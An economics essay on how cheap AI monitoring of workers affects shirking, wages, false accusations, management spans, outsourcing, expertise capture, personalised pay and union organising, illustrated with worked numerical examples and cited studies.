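
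Yet managers turned down the free tracker on 35 percent of the trucks that de Rochambeau selected. They tended to accept it for drivers who were slower, had more accidents, broke more rules and got on less well with them. De Rochambeau explains this with a model adapted from Bénabou and Tirole, in which a driver's average effort is

(v_a + v_m·m)/k + μ/(1 + m²σ_m²/σ_a²).

Here *m* is how tight the monitoring is, *v_a* is how much drivers care about the work itself, *v_m* is how strongly they respond to rewards and penalties, and *k* is how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome. The variances σ_a² and σ_m² measure how much drivers differ in *v_a* and *v_m*. Finally, *μ* is how much a driver wants the manager to see him as someone who works hard unprompted.

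Tighter monitoring raises the first part of the formula, because rewards and penalties follow effort more closely. It lowers the second part, because working hard under a tracker shows little about the driver. Suppose everything except *m* and *μ* equals 1, and monitoring tightens from 0.5 to 1.5. A driver with a *μ* of 1 raises his effort from 2.3 to 2.8, while one with a *μ* of 3 lowers his from 3.9 to 3.4, though he still works harder than the first.

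The evidence for this is suggestive. De Rochambeau sorted drivers into thirds by how likely managers were to want a tracker on them. In the least likely third, managers said that drivers followed the rules less and took worse care of their trucks after monitoring, and the drivers liked their firm less. But these are ratings on a ten-point scale from groups of about 50 drivers, few of whom had a tracker. The paper is also inconsistent about speed. The introduction reports larger gains for drivers who had been slow, and a later passage reports larger gains for those who had been fast. Some managers may also have refused a tracker because a trusted driver disliked it and talked them out of it.

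### Fundraisers who cheated when audits thinned out

Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, ran a field experiment with a company that raised money by phone from American call centres. Staff earned more when they got more pledges, which gave them a reason to report false ones. The company called some of the supposed donors to check. During the experiment, it varied how many of the false pledges it reported to the call centres, so that monitoring seemed weaker at some times than at others.

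A significant share of the staff invented more pledges when getting caught seemed less likely, as Shapiro and Stiglitz would expect. Many others did not change their behaviour. Those who thought the company treated its staff badly were the most likely to take advantage. *The Invisible Eye* also found better call quality where supervisors assessed employees more often, though they may do so more in places that are better run anyway.

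These results are consistent with each other if the effect of monitoring depends on both the worker and the task. Monitoring helped when workers were already cutting corners, as with the fundraisers who felt badly treated and the slower Liberian drivers. It did little to improve the work of people who would have done the job properly anyway, and it may have discouraged some of them.

The tasks also differed. A false pledge is always bad work, and an employer can expose it with one phone call. On the phone assembly lines in China, the best method was often one that managers had not approved, so an observer who enforced the rules slowed the work. Monitoring should therefore work best where the employer already knows the right way to do the job and can tell when workers are doing it that way.

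Effects of this size could easily average out to zero. Suppose all of a firm's workers start with the same output. Under monitoring, the fifth who are slacking produce 20 percent more, while the rest become discouraged and produce 5 percent less. Total output would not change. If the firm monitored only the workers who were slacking, output would rise by 4 percent. Liberian managers could choose whom to monitor in this way because they knew their drivers. Cheap software gives firms less reason to be selective, because scoring one more worker costs little, while lost goodwill is harder to see in a budget.

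### When most of the flags are wrong

Workers who accept monitoring will still object to being falsely accused. Suppose software checks 1,000 workers, of whom 2 percent are shirking. If it catches 95 percent of the shirkers and wrongly flags 3 percent of everyone else, it will flag 19 shirkers and about 29 workers who weren't shirking.

| | Shirking | Not shirking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 29 | 48 |
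| Not flagged | 1 | 951 | 952 |

Only about 39 percent of the flags are correct, although the software classifies about 97 percent of the workers correctly. Only 2 percent of the workers are shirking, so even a small error rate among the honest ones produces more false flags than correct ones. If 20 percent were shirking, 89 percent of the flags would be correct. The flags are therefore least reliable where staff are most honest, which is also where monitoring can improve work least.

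A second check helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Requiring two flags would then leave 18 shirkers and about one honest worker accused, so roughly 95 percent of the accusations would be right. But if the software misreads the same people every time, perhaps because of an accent or an unusual way of working, all 29 honest workers it flagged the first time will fail the second check too.

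Current call scoring does worse on a single check than this example. If it misjudged 13 percent of both shirkers and honest workers, the error rate given earlier, and 2 percent of workers were shirking, only 12 percent of single flags would be right.

### How errors raise the wage

False accusations raised the wage in the one-period model, and they do the same in Shapiro and Stiglitz's. Let *f* be the yearly rate at which employers fire honest workers by mistake and *q* the rate at which they fire shirkers. *J* and *S* are again the values of working properly and of shirking, and *V* is the value of being unemployed, which appeared earlier as *N*:

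- Working: rJ = w − e − (b + f)(J − V)
- Shirking: rS = w − (b + q)(S − V)

The employer needs *J* to be at least as large as *S*. Setting them equal and subtracting gives J − V = e/(q − f). Putting this back into the first equation gives the lowest wage that prevents shirking:

w = rV + e + (r + b + f)e/(q − f).

With no errors, *f* is zero and the formula is the original no-shirking condition. Errors raise the wage needed to prevent shirking because the job is worth less to an honest worker who may lose it anyway, and because working properly does less to reduce the risk of losing it. If *f* reached *q*, no wage would prevent shirking, because working properly would not reduce that risk at all.

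The call-centre agent described at the start has an outside option worth $17 an hour and an effort cost of $2. As before, *r* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.2. The table gives the premium above $19 an hour that the employer has to pay if it fires anyone who fails a single check.

| Checks a year | 95% of shirkers caught, no false flags | 95% caught, 3% false flags | 87% caught, 13% false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
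| 1 | 53 cents | 61 cents | $1.03 |
| 12 | 4 cents | 11 cents | 41 cents |
| 250 | 0.2 cents | 7 cents | 35 cents |

A firm whose supervisor caught shirkers three times a year and never made a mistake would need to pay a wage premium of only 17 cents. With software that checks monthly and has a 13 percent error rate, the firm would catch shirkers more than three times as often but need to pay a premium of 41 cents. Inaccurate monitoring can therefore raise the wage a firm must pay.

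More checks don't solve this. If every check has the same error rates, *q* and *f* grow together, and the premium never falls below e·f/(q − f), which is 35 cents in the last column. To get below that, the employer has to judge more accurately, for example by looking at many calls before it acts.

No sensible employer would fire workers on a single flag, mainly because of the cost of replacing them. With monthly checks and a 13 percent error rate, it would dismiss an honest worker from each post about every eight months. Recruiting and training replacements would almost certainly cost more than the wage premium of 41 cents an hour. The premium matters more for milder penalties, such as lost bonuses or shifts, which an employer can impose often without replacing anyone.

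### Errors that fall on the same people

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that AI verdicts can flip when the agent's name changes, which raises a further problem for setting wages. Suppose monthly checks catch 95 percent of shirkers in every group, but wrongly flag 13 percent of honest workers in one group and 3 percent in the others. Workers in that group need a wage premium of 37 cents and the others need 11 cents, but an employer usually pays one wage for the job.

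If the firm pays everyone 11 cents, people in the second group do better by shirking, even though they are just as willing to work as their colleagues. Some of them may stop trying, and their records will seem to confirm that the software was right about them. This prediction comes from the model and assumes that people know how often the software misjudges them. Nobody has yet shown this effect with AI scores.

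The two tests of call scoring, by Laskar and colleagues and by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, don't show how serious the problem is in practice, because neither tracked whether agents got warnings or lost bonuses over scoring mistakes.

An employer can estimate its own software's error rate by having people judge a random sample of calls without seeing the software's scores. Checking only the flagged calls would miss the shirking that the software overlooked. At $10 to $20 a call, a sample of 200 would cost $2,000 to $4,000 and measure an error rate of 13 percent to within about five percentage points. Comparing groups of workers takes a sample that large for each group, so a small employer may never learn whether its software treats the groups alike.

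## Does cheap monitoring make firms larger, flatter or more reliant on contractors?

Large firms can spread the cost of checking their scoring software over more workers. Economists have also long argued that firms stop growing partly because managers lose control over people far below them. If so, cheap monitoring should let firms grow and get by with fewer managers. But a company that can check work from a distance may no longer need to employ the people who do it.

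### Why supervision limits firm size

A manager's *span of control* is the number of people who report directly to them. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2003) summarises the early theory. A manager's time is limited, so a growing firm needs more managers, and then managers to supervise those managers. Each new *layer* of management weakens the top's control over the bottom. In Oliver Williamson's 1967 model of this, each layer achieves only a fixed share of what the layer above wants.

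Suppose a worker produces $50 an hour if head office's instructions reach the shop floor intact, and costs $40 an hour, including a share of the managers' pay. If each layer of managers loses 5 percent of the remaining value, a firm with four layers gets $40.73 an hour from each worker and makes a small profit. With five layers, it gets $38.69 and makes a loss. If each manager supervises eight people, the firm should stop at four layers and about 4,100 workers. If better monitoring cut the loss to 1 percent a layer, the firm could have 22 layers and still make a profit, so something else, such as demand for its products, would limit its size.

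Whether control weakens like this depends on how supervision works. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed in 1978 that the number of layers limits a firm's size only if employees know when they are being watched. They can then slack off the rest of the time. Supervisors who do so watch their own staff less, so the slack grows with each layer down. If checks come without warning, everyone has to keep working, however many layers there are. Operators in the Chinese phone factory could tell when to follow the official method because they recognised managers by the colour of their hats.

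In this theory, software that scores every call removes the limit for work it can evaluate, because no moment goes unwatched. It does less for the firm's upper layers, where people make decisions that may take years to prove right or wrong.

### Layers and managers in a firm with 10,000 workers

A firm with 10,000 front-line workers and a span of eight needs 1,250 supervisors, 157 managers to oversee them, and so on up to one chief executive. The table compares this with a span of 40. In the last column, only the front-line span is wider, since monitoring software helps most there.

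| Managers needed | Span of 8 | Span of 40 | 40 on the front line, 8 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line supervisors | 1,250 | 250 | 250 |
| Second layer | 157 | 7 | 32 |
| Third layer | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Fourth layer | 3 | – | 1 |
| Fifth layer | 1 | – | – |
| Total | 1,431 | 258 | 287 |

The formula in Farach (2026), *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, divides the logarithm of the number of workers by the logarithm of the span and rounds up, which gives the same number of layers for the first two columns.

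If a manager costs $100,000 a year, increasing the number of people each manager supervises from 8 to 40 saves about $117 million a year, or $5.90 for every hour a front-line worker works. Scoring all of a call-centre agent's calls costs only 15 to 39 cents an hour, so the largest savings from cheap monitoring may come from employing fewer supervisors.

Nearly all of these savings come from the bottom of the hierarchy, and firms may have good reason to keep the upper spans narrow anyway. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* finds that, to minimise wages and delays in decision-making, a firm should generally have wider spans towards the bottom.

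### What managers do besides watching

A manager who works 40 hours a week has five hours for each person when supervising eight people, and one hour when supervising 40. Whether an hour is enough depends on how much of the manager's time went to monitoring, since managers also coach, settle disputes and make decisions that software can't.

Farach, an economist at Microsoft, models this by splitting the time each worker takes into a routine part, which AI can shrink, and a floor, which it can't. The time per worker, as a share of the manager's total, is

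c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK),

where *c₀* is the share before AI, *f* is the floor, *K* is the amount of AI and *γ* is how well it works. The largest possible span is 1/c. Suppose each worker takes five hours a week, four of them routine. If AI removes three quarters of the routine part, the span rises from 8 to 20. However good the AI gets, it can't go above 40, because each worker still takes one hour. With no floor, spans could widen forever. Farach assumes the floor and doesn't measure it, so the model can't show where real spans would stop.

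AI monitoring can also create work for managers. At the earlier error rate of 13 percent, 40 careful call-centre agents would receive about 4,640 false flags a month. That is far too many for one manager to check, so a manager could supervise 40 agents only by relying on each agent's total number of flags.

Supervision is only one explanation for why hierarchies exist. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) compares it with theories in which managers process information or solve problems. In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, workers handle common problems and pass rare ones up to managers who know more. For example, a call-centre agent might ask a supervisor about an unusual refund.

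Technology can move such decisions up or down the hierarchy. If a chatbot tells the agent how to handle the refund, the agent can decide more without the supervisor. If better messaging makes it easy to ask the supervisor, the firm can hire agents who know less, and supervisors make more of the decisions. Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen (2014) found evidence of both effects. Software that gave workers and plant managers better information was associated with more autonomy, while company networks that made communication easier were associated with less.

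*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy (2025)* finds a similar split in the effects of a single technology. In some cases, the firm trains its workers more because AI speeds up what they already know how to do. Better-trained workers need less help, so each expert can supervise more of them. If productivity gains are large enough, the hierarchy eventually shrinks to a single layer of experts with AI assistants. In other cases, the firm hires less skilled workers and uses AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge.

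Monitoring can also give workers more authority or less. A manager who can check decisions afterwards may let staff make more of them, or may enforce an official procedure more strictly. Workers in flatter firms therefore do not necessarily have more say.

### Are firms getting flatter?

Large American firms were becoming flatter long before AI could evaluate workers. Rajan and Wulf found that, across more than 300 of these firms, the average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from 4.4 in 1986 to 8.2 in 1998. The number of positions between the chief executive and division heads fell by more than a quarter. Division heads who moved closer to the top got higher pay and stronger long-term incentives. This looks more like a shift from supervision to performance pay than like closer supervision.

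More recent figures show wider spans, but mostly in a minority of teams. Harter's *Span of Control* reports Gallup surveys in which the average American manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50 percent more than in 2013. The median was still only five or six. Most of the latest increase came from teams of 25 or more, which 13 percent of managers lead. Those teams must contain at least a quarter of all the employees in the survey, so changes in them affect many workers even though the typical manager's span has hardly changed.

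The surveys don't show that monitoring software caused the increase. Many employers have cut middle managers to save money, with or without new technology. Gallup also found that 97 percent of managers do some work other than managing, and that the median manager spends 40 percent of the week on it. That leaves 24 hours of a 40-hour week for managing. Gallup, which sells services for managers, recommends giving each employee 15 to 30 minutes of feedback a week, which would take 10 to 20 of those hours for a manager with 40 people.

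Ewens and Giroud measured layers of hierarchy directly, using 18.1 million online résumés to work out who outranks whom at 3,454 American public companies. They found that firms became flatter after adopting AI. In an earlier version of the study, this result is significant only at the 10 percent level, which is weak evidence. The estimated average number of layers was ten in that version and six in the revised one, so the measure is also sensitive to the details of the method.

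*More AI means more managers* describes a study of 375 million job advertisements by economists at IESE, a Spanish business school. Firms that adopted more AI between 2010 and 2022 advertised more management jobs, both in number and as a share of all vacancies. The advertised jobs required more collaboration and creativity and less routine administration. These firms could still have ended up with fewer managers, because adverts measure hiring rather than the number of people employed. They may have been replacing administrators with a smaller number of managers who had other skills.

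Neither study tests the theory of supervision. Ewens and Giroud measure AI adoption by how many AI specialists a firm tries to hire, which is a poor indicator of whether it monitors workers. Most of the data also predate software that could read a transcript as well as a supervisor can.

### When AI agents join the team

AI can also do some of the work, which changes how the remaining people watch each other. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team that works in sequence. Each worker sees whether the previous one made an effort, but the firm sees only whether the project succeeds. The cheapest way to motivate the team is to pay everyone a bonus for success, set so that anyone who sees a colleague shirk will shirk too. The first worker then knows that shirking would make the project fail.

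Suppose there are three workers, effort costs each of them $10, and the chance of success is 10, 20, 40 or 80 percent when none, one, two or three of them make an effort. An AI agent also costs $10 but never shirks, and the other workers can't tell it is an AI. The table shows the average cost of getting everyone to work.

| Team | First | Middle | Last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | $11.43 | $13.33 | $20.00 | $44.76 |
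| AI goes first | $10 (AI) | $13.33 | $20.00 | $43.33 |
| AI in the middle | $20.00 | $10 (AI) | $20.00 | $50.00 |
| AI goes last | $13.33 | $20.00 | $10 (AI) | $43.33 |

Replacing the last worker with an AI saves $1.43 rather than the apparent $10, because the AI doesn't react when a colleague shirks, so the other two workers need bigger bonuses. Putting the AI in the middle costs more than having no AI, because the last worker no longer learns what the first one did. In the full model, the firm does best by choosing at random whether to replace the first or the last worker, and it never replaces the middle one. Average pay rises and the pay gap within the team narrows. If it could choose, the firm would prefer an AI that sometimes shirks.

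These results depend on the firm being unable to see who made an effort. If monitoring software showed this, the firm could pay each person $10, assuming they had no better alternative, and a three-person team would cost $30 instead of $44.76. Workers would lose everything they now gain because the firm needs them to watch each other.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, ask what AI would do to the size of firms. They separate *competence*, which is how good the members of a firm are at their tasks, from *coordination*, which is how well they work together as the firm grows. In their example, output per person is highest when the number of people is

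m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1,

where *y* measures coordination. Competence doesn't appear in the formula, because it raises output per person equally at every size. If *y* is 0.75, the best size is 6 people. It is 16.5 if *y* is 0.9 and 174 if *y* is 0.99. If *y* reaches 1, output per person keeps rising and no size is too large.

Monitoring would raise *y* to the extent that large firms' problems come from people pursuing their own goals. But Imas and colleagues also attribute those problems to limited attention and to details lost when people hand work over, which monitoring wouldn't fix. They expect the limit on firm size to disappear only if AI agents coordinate much better than people, which could happen because copies of the same model can share everything they know. In their view, AI agents still coordinate poorly, and more competent AI may at first make firms smaller, because a manager with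 AI agents needs fewer staff.

### Employing people or contracting out

Monitoring can also affect which work a firm does itself. Ownership can replace monitoring. A trucker who owns the truck has a reason to look after it, and a franchisee, who keeps an outlet's profit, has a reason to supervise its staff. When employers can see and prove how people behave, they have less need for ownership as an incentive. Baker and Hubbard use this reasoning to explain why on-board computers were associated with fewer owner-operators and larger trucking firms.

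Many contractors don't have this incentive, though. A cleaner who works for a cleaning company earns an hourly wage, just as an employee of the client would, but the client can't supervise the cleaner as easily. Better monitoring removes a reason for the client to use its own staff.

| Cost per hour of work | Own employee | Contractor's employee |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, including the contractor's margin | $25 | $22 |
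| Cost of poor work before remote monitoring | $2 | $6 |
| Total before | $27 | $28 |
| Cost of poor work with remote monitoring | $1 | $1 |
| Total after | $26 | $23 |

Cheap monitoring therefore favours whichever arrangement, employment or contracting, suffered more from behaviour that nobody could see. It should lead firms to hire contractors who own their equipment as employees, and to contract out jobs they kept in-house only to supervise them.

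### Franchises, taxis and delivery vans

Franchising fits this theory. James Brickley and Frederick Dark found in 1987 that chains tended to own the outlets near their monitoring offices and franchise the distant ones, which cost more to visit. If cameras and till software let a chain watch distant outlets as closely as nearby ones, it should want to own more of the distant ones. But distant outlets may differ in other ways, such as having fewer customers, so a better test would be whether chains buy back franchises after installing such software.

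A chain can also use monitoring software without buying the outlet. Franchisees own most Burger King restaurants, so Burger King's headset chatbot can check whether workers the company doesn't employ are polite. The franchisee still puts up the money and has a reason to run the restaurant well.

App-based driving shows how far a company can direct people who aren't its employees. A taxi driver can take a needlessly long route, and a passenger from out of town may not notice. Uber records the route and lets passengers rate the driver. VoxEU's *How digital platforms reduce moral hazard* reports that passengers rated 73.5 percent of UberX trips in New York and that Uber adjusted the fare on one trip in 170. Passengers complained about only one taxi trip in 6,356.

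Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2021), in *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard*, compared trips with the same best route and followed drivers who switched from taxis to Uber. Taxi drivers detoured by about 7 percent on airport routes, and by more when the passenger wasn't local. Uber drivers also detoured on airport routes when surge pricing was high, which suggests that monitoring doesn't prevent detours that pay well enough.

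Uber could monitor its drivers this closely without hiring them, and the trade-off in trucking helps explain why. Carriers wanted to own their trucks partly because an owner-operator far from home could refuse a load and bargain for higher pay. If an Uber driver refuses a trip, the app can offer it to another driver nearby, so Uber loses little by letting drivers own their cars.

Amazon goes further by directing workers through companies that do employ them. ABC News' *US labor regulator says Amazon is a joint employer* reported in 2024 that more than 275,000 drivers worked for Amazon's contractors, which the company calls delivery service partners. Unions say that Amazon sets the drivers' routes and delivery targets and monitors their performance. In 2021, Amazon began putting AI cameras in the contractors' vans. FreightWaves' *Teamsters fighting deal between Amazon and NLRB on joint employer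 status* reports that the drivers may wear Amazon uniforms and drive Amazon-branded trucks, but their tax forms list the contractor as their employer.

This arrangement has large consequences when workers organise. The owner of one contractor in Palmdale, California, recognised the drivers' union. Amazon then ended the contract, and 84 drivers lost their jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Delivery drivers at third-party company in Palmdale are Amazon employees, NLRB finds* (2024). Amazon says it ended the contract because of safety violations, which the owner disputes.

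Prosecutors at the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American law on unions, argued that Amazon was the drivers' *joint employer*, meaning it shared an employer's legal duties. The board moved to settle the case in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Labor Board Pushes to Settle Major Amazon Contractor Case*, 2026). A judge accepted the settlement without finding that Amazon was a joint employer, and the Teamsters (2026) said they would appeal. It is still unsettled whether this much control makes a company an employer.

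Amazon uses contractors to deliver parcels and has talked publicly about cutting management jobs, so one company can become flatter and rely on contractors at the same time. Its delivery network doesn't show that monitoring caused the outsourcing, because retailers have long hired outside firms to deliver parcels. Monitoring does give a retailer detailed control over contracted drivers, which it could once get only by employing them.

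### What outsourcing does to pay

Many large firms pay all their staff well, including people whose jobs pay little elsewhere. A cleaner at a bank may earn more than a cleaner at a cleaning company. Moving the job to a contractor lets the bank stop paying that premium without cutting the wages of its other staff.

In *Does Outsourcing Reduce Wages in the Low-Wage Service Occupations?* (2010), Arindrajit Dube and Ethan Kaplan found that American janitors who worked for contractors earned 4 to 7 percent less than similar janitors whom firms employed directly, and that guards earned 8 to 24 percent less. Contractors also offered worse health benefits, so benefits didn't make up for the lower wages. The range for guards is wide because the estimate depends on how the comparison allows for differences between workers.

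*The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing and the Evolution of the German Wage Structure* (Goldschmidt and Schmieder, 2017) uses social security records to track food, cleaning, security and logistics jobs that German firms outsourced. Wages in those jobs fell by about 10 to 15 percent relative to similar jobs that stayed in-house, mainly because workers lost the premium their old employer had paid. Outsourcing of cleaning, security and logistics explains about 9 percent of the rise in German wage inequality since the 1980s.

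These losses are larger than the direct effect of monitoring in the efficiency-wage example, where a firm that improved its monitoring before its rivals could cut pay by less than 5 percent. Cheap monitoring might therefore hurt workers in such services more by making outsourcing practical than by making shirkers easier to catch. However, neither study measured monitoring, and much of this outsourcing happened before firms could monitor contractors' staff remotely. The studies therefore don't show how many more jobs firms would outsource if monitoring became nearly free.

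Workers who become employees because of monitoring may gain less pay than workers lose when they are outsourced. For example, a trucker who stops being an owner-operator may join a carrier that pays no wage premium. Changing the number of layers in a firm's hierarchy can also affect pay. *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg) found that French manufacturers that grew a lot added layers and then paid lower average wages in each existing layer. If the reverse holds, firms that remove layers would pay their remaining staff more on average, perhaps because they would need people who could solve more problems on their own.

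## How else does monitoring data shift bargaining power, and what can limit the shift?

In the efficiency-wage models, an employer uses monitoring data once, to judge whether a worker did the job. But an employer can also keep the data and use it to train AI, to estimate the lowest pay each worker would accept, or to predict who might organise or leave. All of these uses can weaken workers in pay negotiations, even if nobody shirks.

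### Recordings that outlast the worker

A worker's know-how normally leaves when the worker does, so the employer has to keep paying for it. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes how employers can come to keep it. For example, a support agent replaces an AI assistant's unsuitable reply with one that makes an exception for a customer in hardship. The company logs both replies, a quality team turns the agent's version into an approved example, and engineers use the pair to tune the next assistant. If the agent then resigns, the company keeps a copy of that judgement. Someone can still find the example, delete it or hand over a copy while it is in a database, but nobody can reliably remove one worker's contribution from a model trained on it.

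Copying skills this way can help other workers. Ekelhart and colleagues cite a study of more than 5,000 support workers, in which an assistant trained on successful colleagues' conversations raised productivity by 15 percent on average. Novices and lower-skilled workers gained most, while the company came to depend less on the colleagues whose conversations had trained the assistant.

In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) tested whether workers hold back once they understand this. In early 2025 they showed each of 1,039 full-time American employees one of two short videos about AI at work. Both videos described the same AI abilities, but only one explained that AI can learn them from records that employers collect on their staff.

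People who saw that explanation scored 35 percent higher on an index of unwillingness to share what they know with their employer, for example by documenting their work, recording a demonstration or accepting more monitoring. They also scored 19 percent higher on an index of evasive behavior, such as working more slowly or avoiding monitored channels, but that difference is not statistically significant.

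These answers are only intentions, but the participants also earned money by taking surveys, so the researchers could test whether they would share data from that work. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises the March 2026 revision, which has 971 participants. Of those who saw the explanation, 41 percent refused to share their past survey data for a $10 bonus, compared with 25 percent of the others. In the 2025 draft, nearly everyone agreed to share that day's answers, and the explanation reduced willingness by only 3 percent, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on what data people are asked to share.

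Meta met the same reluctance. In April 2026 it told staff that it would log their keystrokes and mouse movements to teach AI models how people use computers. It later let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes or ask for an exemption, according to Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026). More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta suspended the programme only after an engineer found that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations.

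### Two agents and one AI

Cullen and colleagues' model explains why workers might hold back and why owning their data may not protect them. In the model, AI improves the employer's outside option, meaning what the firm would still produce if it failed to agree with a worker.

Suppose two call-centre agents, Ana and Ben, each produce $100 a day and split it evenly with the firm. This year the firm records them and builds an AI that can produce $60 a day at each desk without an agent. Either agent's recordings alone are enough to build it. Next year, hiring Ana adds only $40 a day to what the firm could produce without her, and she gets half of that. The same is true of Ben. Both keep their jobs because they still do better work than the AI, but each agent's daily pay falls from $50 to $20.

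Ana could hide what she knows by keeping her tricks out of the recorded system. If Ben shares everything, hiding gains her nothing, because the firm can copy Ben. If both hide everything, the AI is worthless, but their work this year has no value either.

Even if each agent owns their recordings and can refuse to sell them, each still earns $20 next year, because the firm can use the other agent's recordings at no extra cost. With only two agents, higher pay this year partly makes up for the low pay next year. Hiring Ana gives the firm a second set of recordings, which lets it pay Ben $20 next year instead of $50. Ana gets half of that $30 saving on top of her usual $50.

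| Who controls the recordings | Daily pay this year | Daily pay next year | Worker's total | Firm's total per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody records | $50 | $50 | $100 | $100 |
| Firm, and both agents share everything | $50 | $20 | $70 | $130 |
| Firm, and both agents hide everything | $0 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Each agent separately | $65 | $20 | $85 | $115 |
| Both agents together | $50 | $50 | $100 | $100 |

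With a third agent, one more set of recordings is worth nothing to the firm, and each worker's total under individual ownership falls to $70. More generally, Cullen and colleagues prove that when at least three equally skilled workers have interchangeable recordings, individual ownership leaves all of them worse off than no recording, however strong their bargaining position.

In the last row, Ana and Ben negotiate jointly, so the firm gets both sets of recordings or neither. If the AI could do $120 of work at each desk, each agent would get $110 over the two years, and the firm would get $110 per agent. Each agent would get $85 under separate ownership, so collective ownership lets workers share in the gains from a good AI.

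However, about 64 percent of workers who had seen the explanation liked the idea of individual ownership, compared with 46 percent each for collective ownership and a ban on using work data to develop AI.

The case for collective ownership depends on the firm having no other way to build the AI. If it could buy an equally good $60 assistant trained on another company's calls, Ana and Ben would get $20 each next year no matter who owned their recordings. The same would be true if the firm could train the AI on recordings of former workers. The model also assumes that a union has no internal conflicts, but a star agent's recordings may be worth far more than a beginner's, and the star may prefer to sell alone.

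### Pay set one worker at a time

A worker's *reservation wage* is the lowest pay they will accept. Employers usually have to guess it. They also tend to pay everyone in a job the same rate, so workers who would have accepted less earn the difference as a rent. An app that offers individual jobs can estimate each worker's reservation wage more accurately from the offers they accept or decline.

Suppose each delivery is worth $20 to an app company, and three drivers would do one delivery each for a minimum of $10, $12 and $18 (their reservation wages). If the company has to offer one rate, $12 is the most profitable. Two drivers accept, the company makes $16, and the first driver gets $2 more than their minimum. If the company knows each driver's reservation wage, it pays $10, $12 and $18, and makes $20. The third driver now gets work too, so the total value rises from $18 to $20. But the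 first driver loses $2, and no driver is paid more than their minimum.

Competition for workers limits this. If another app would pay the first driver $14, the driver won't accept $10 for long, so the method works best where workers have few alternatives. Drivers who suspect how it works can also turn down good offers to make it seem that they require higher pay, much as workers hold back output to keep a target low.

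The best-known critics, law professor Veena Dubal and political scientist Wilneida Negrón, call the practice "surveillance pay" in Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*. They cite an experiment in which Uber and Lyft drivers compared their screens and found different pay for the same work. They also report that people who drive longer hours earn less per hour, and that the Saturday earnings of a Lyft driver called Nicole kept shrinking although she drove as hard as before.

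This shows that pay varies unpredictably, but not that the apps estimate what each driver would accept. Nicole's earnings might have fallen because more people were driving on Saturdays. Women driving for Uber earn about 7 percent less than men even though the pay formula ignores gender, so unequal earnings can arise without an algorithm designed to pay some people less. A worker-led study that put Californian drivers' earnings at $6.20 an hour is also weak evidence of personalised pay, because state law guarantees drivers a minimum only for time after they accept a job.

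Dubal and Negrón argue that the practice is spreading to hospitals, call centres, shops and warehouses. They examined 500 companies that sell AI for managing workers and judged 20 of them highly likely to offer products that set pay this way. Sixteen of the 20 connect their products to payroll or personnel systems. But the audit covered only what employers could buy, and did not include pay records from those who bought the products. Many of the features are also ordinary performance pay, such as bonuses and penalties based on scores. Outside app work, nobody has yet shown that employers use data to find the lowest pay each worker will accept.

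### Finding organisers and people about to leave

If workers do better when they negotiate together, an employer gains from knowing who might organize them. A union drive often starts with a few people quietly finding out who agrees with them. Software that reads work messages or tracks who meets whom could expose them at that stage, and the employer might then be able to stop the drive by moving a few people to different shifts.

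Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, has tried a cruder version that scored stores rather than individuals. Business Insider reported in 2020 that the company rated each store's risk of unionising using measures such as staff turnover, racial diversity and the distance to the nearest union office. According to Equitable Growth, a Japanese union has alleged that an employer's pay-setting software targeted organisers with lower pay. Such allegations are hard to prove or refute because workers can't see how the software reaches its results.

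American law bans punishing employees for organising, though it doesn't protect independent contractors. The law is less clear about when monitoring itself is illegal. In 2022 the top prosecutor at the National Labor Relations Board proposed presuming that an employer broke the law if its monitoring as a whole would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from organising. A successor withdrew the proposal in 2025.

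Individualised pay can also weaken unions without anybody spying. Biasi, Cullen and colleagues, in *How Does Wage Inequality Affect the Labor Movement?*, studied union organisers, Wisconsin schoolteachers whose pay became more unequal after a policy change, and screenwriters during their 2023 strike. In all three settings, pay inequality undermined the union. People who could get a good deal on their own were more likely to withdraw support.

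Predicting who will quit is legal in most places and saves employers money. Suppose a firm employs 100 people, ten of whom will leave without a $2,000 raise. If the firm can't tell who they are, it has to give everyone the raise to keep them, which costs $200,000. The other 90 benefit because their colleagues might leave. If software can identify the ten, the firm spends $20,000 and the 90 get nothing. Each worker's raise then depends on whether that worker seems likely to leave. Staff may eventually learn to appear likely to leave by updating their online profiles or taking calls from recruiters.

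### Records that help the worker

Cheap records can also strengthen workers' bargaining position. A warehouse worker whose scanner logs a first item at 5:50 but whose pay starts at 6:00 loses ten minutes' pay a day, or about $830 a year at $20 an hour. Before scanners, it would have been the worker's word against the supervisor's. Now the employer's own data can settle the dispute, if the worker can get it. Records can also help workers challenge mistaken discipline. Equitable Growth describes delivery drivers who lost bonuses because AI cameras penalised them when other cars cut in front of them. The same video could have cleared them.

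App workers have already used pooled records. After pay suddenly dropped at Shipt, an American delivery app, its workers collected their own pay data, and the labour group Coworker.org concluded that a new algorithm had cut pay for 40 percent of them. Individual workers could not see this pattern from their own pay. Connecticut's warehouse law gives workers their own speed data and combined figures for colleagues, so they can make the same kind of comparison without a campaign.

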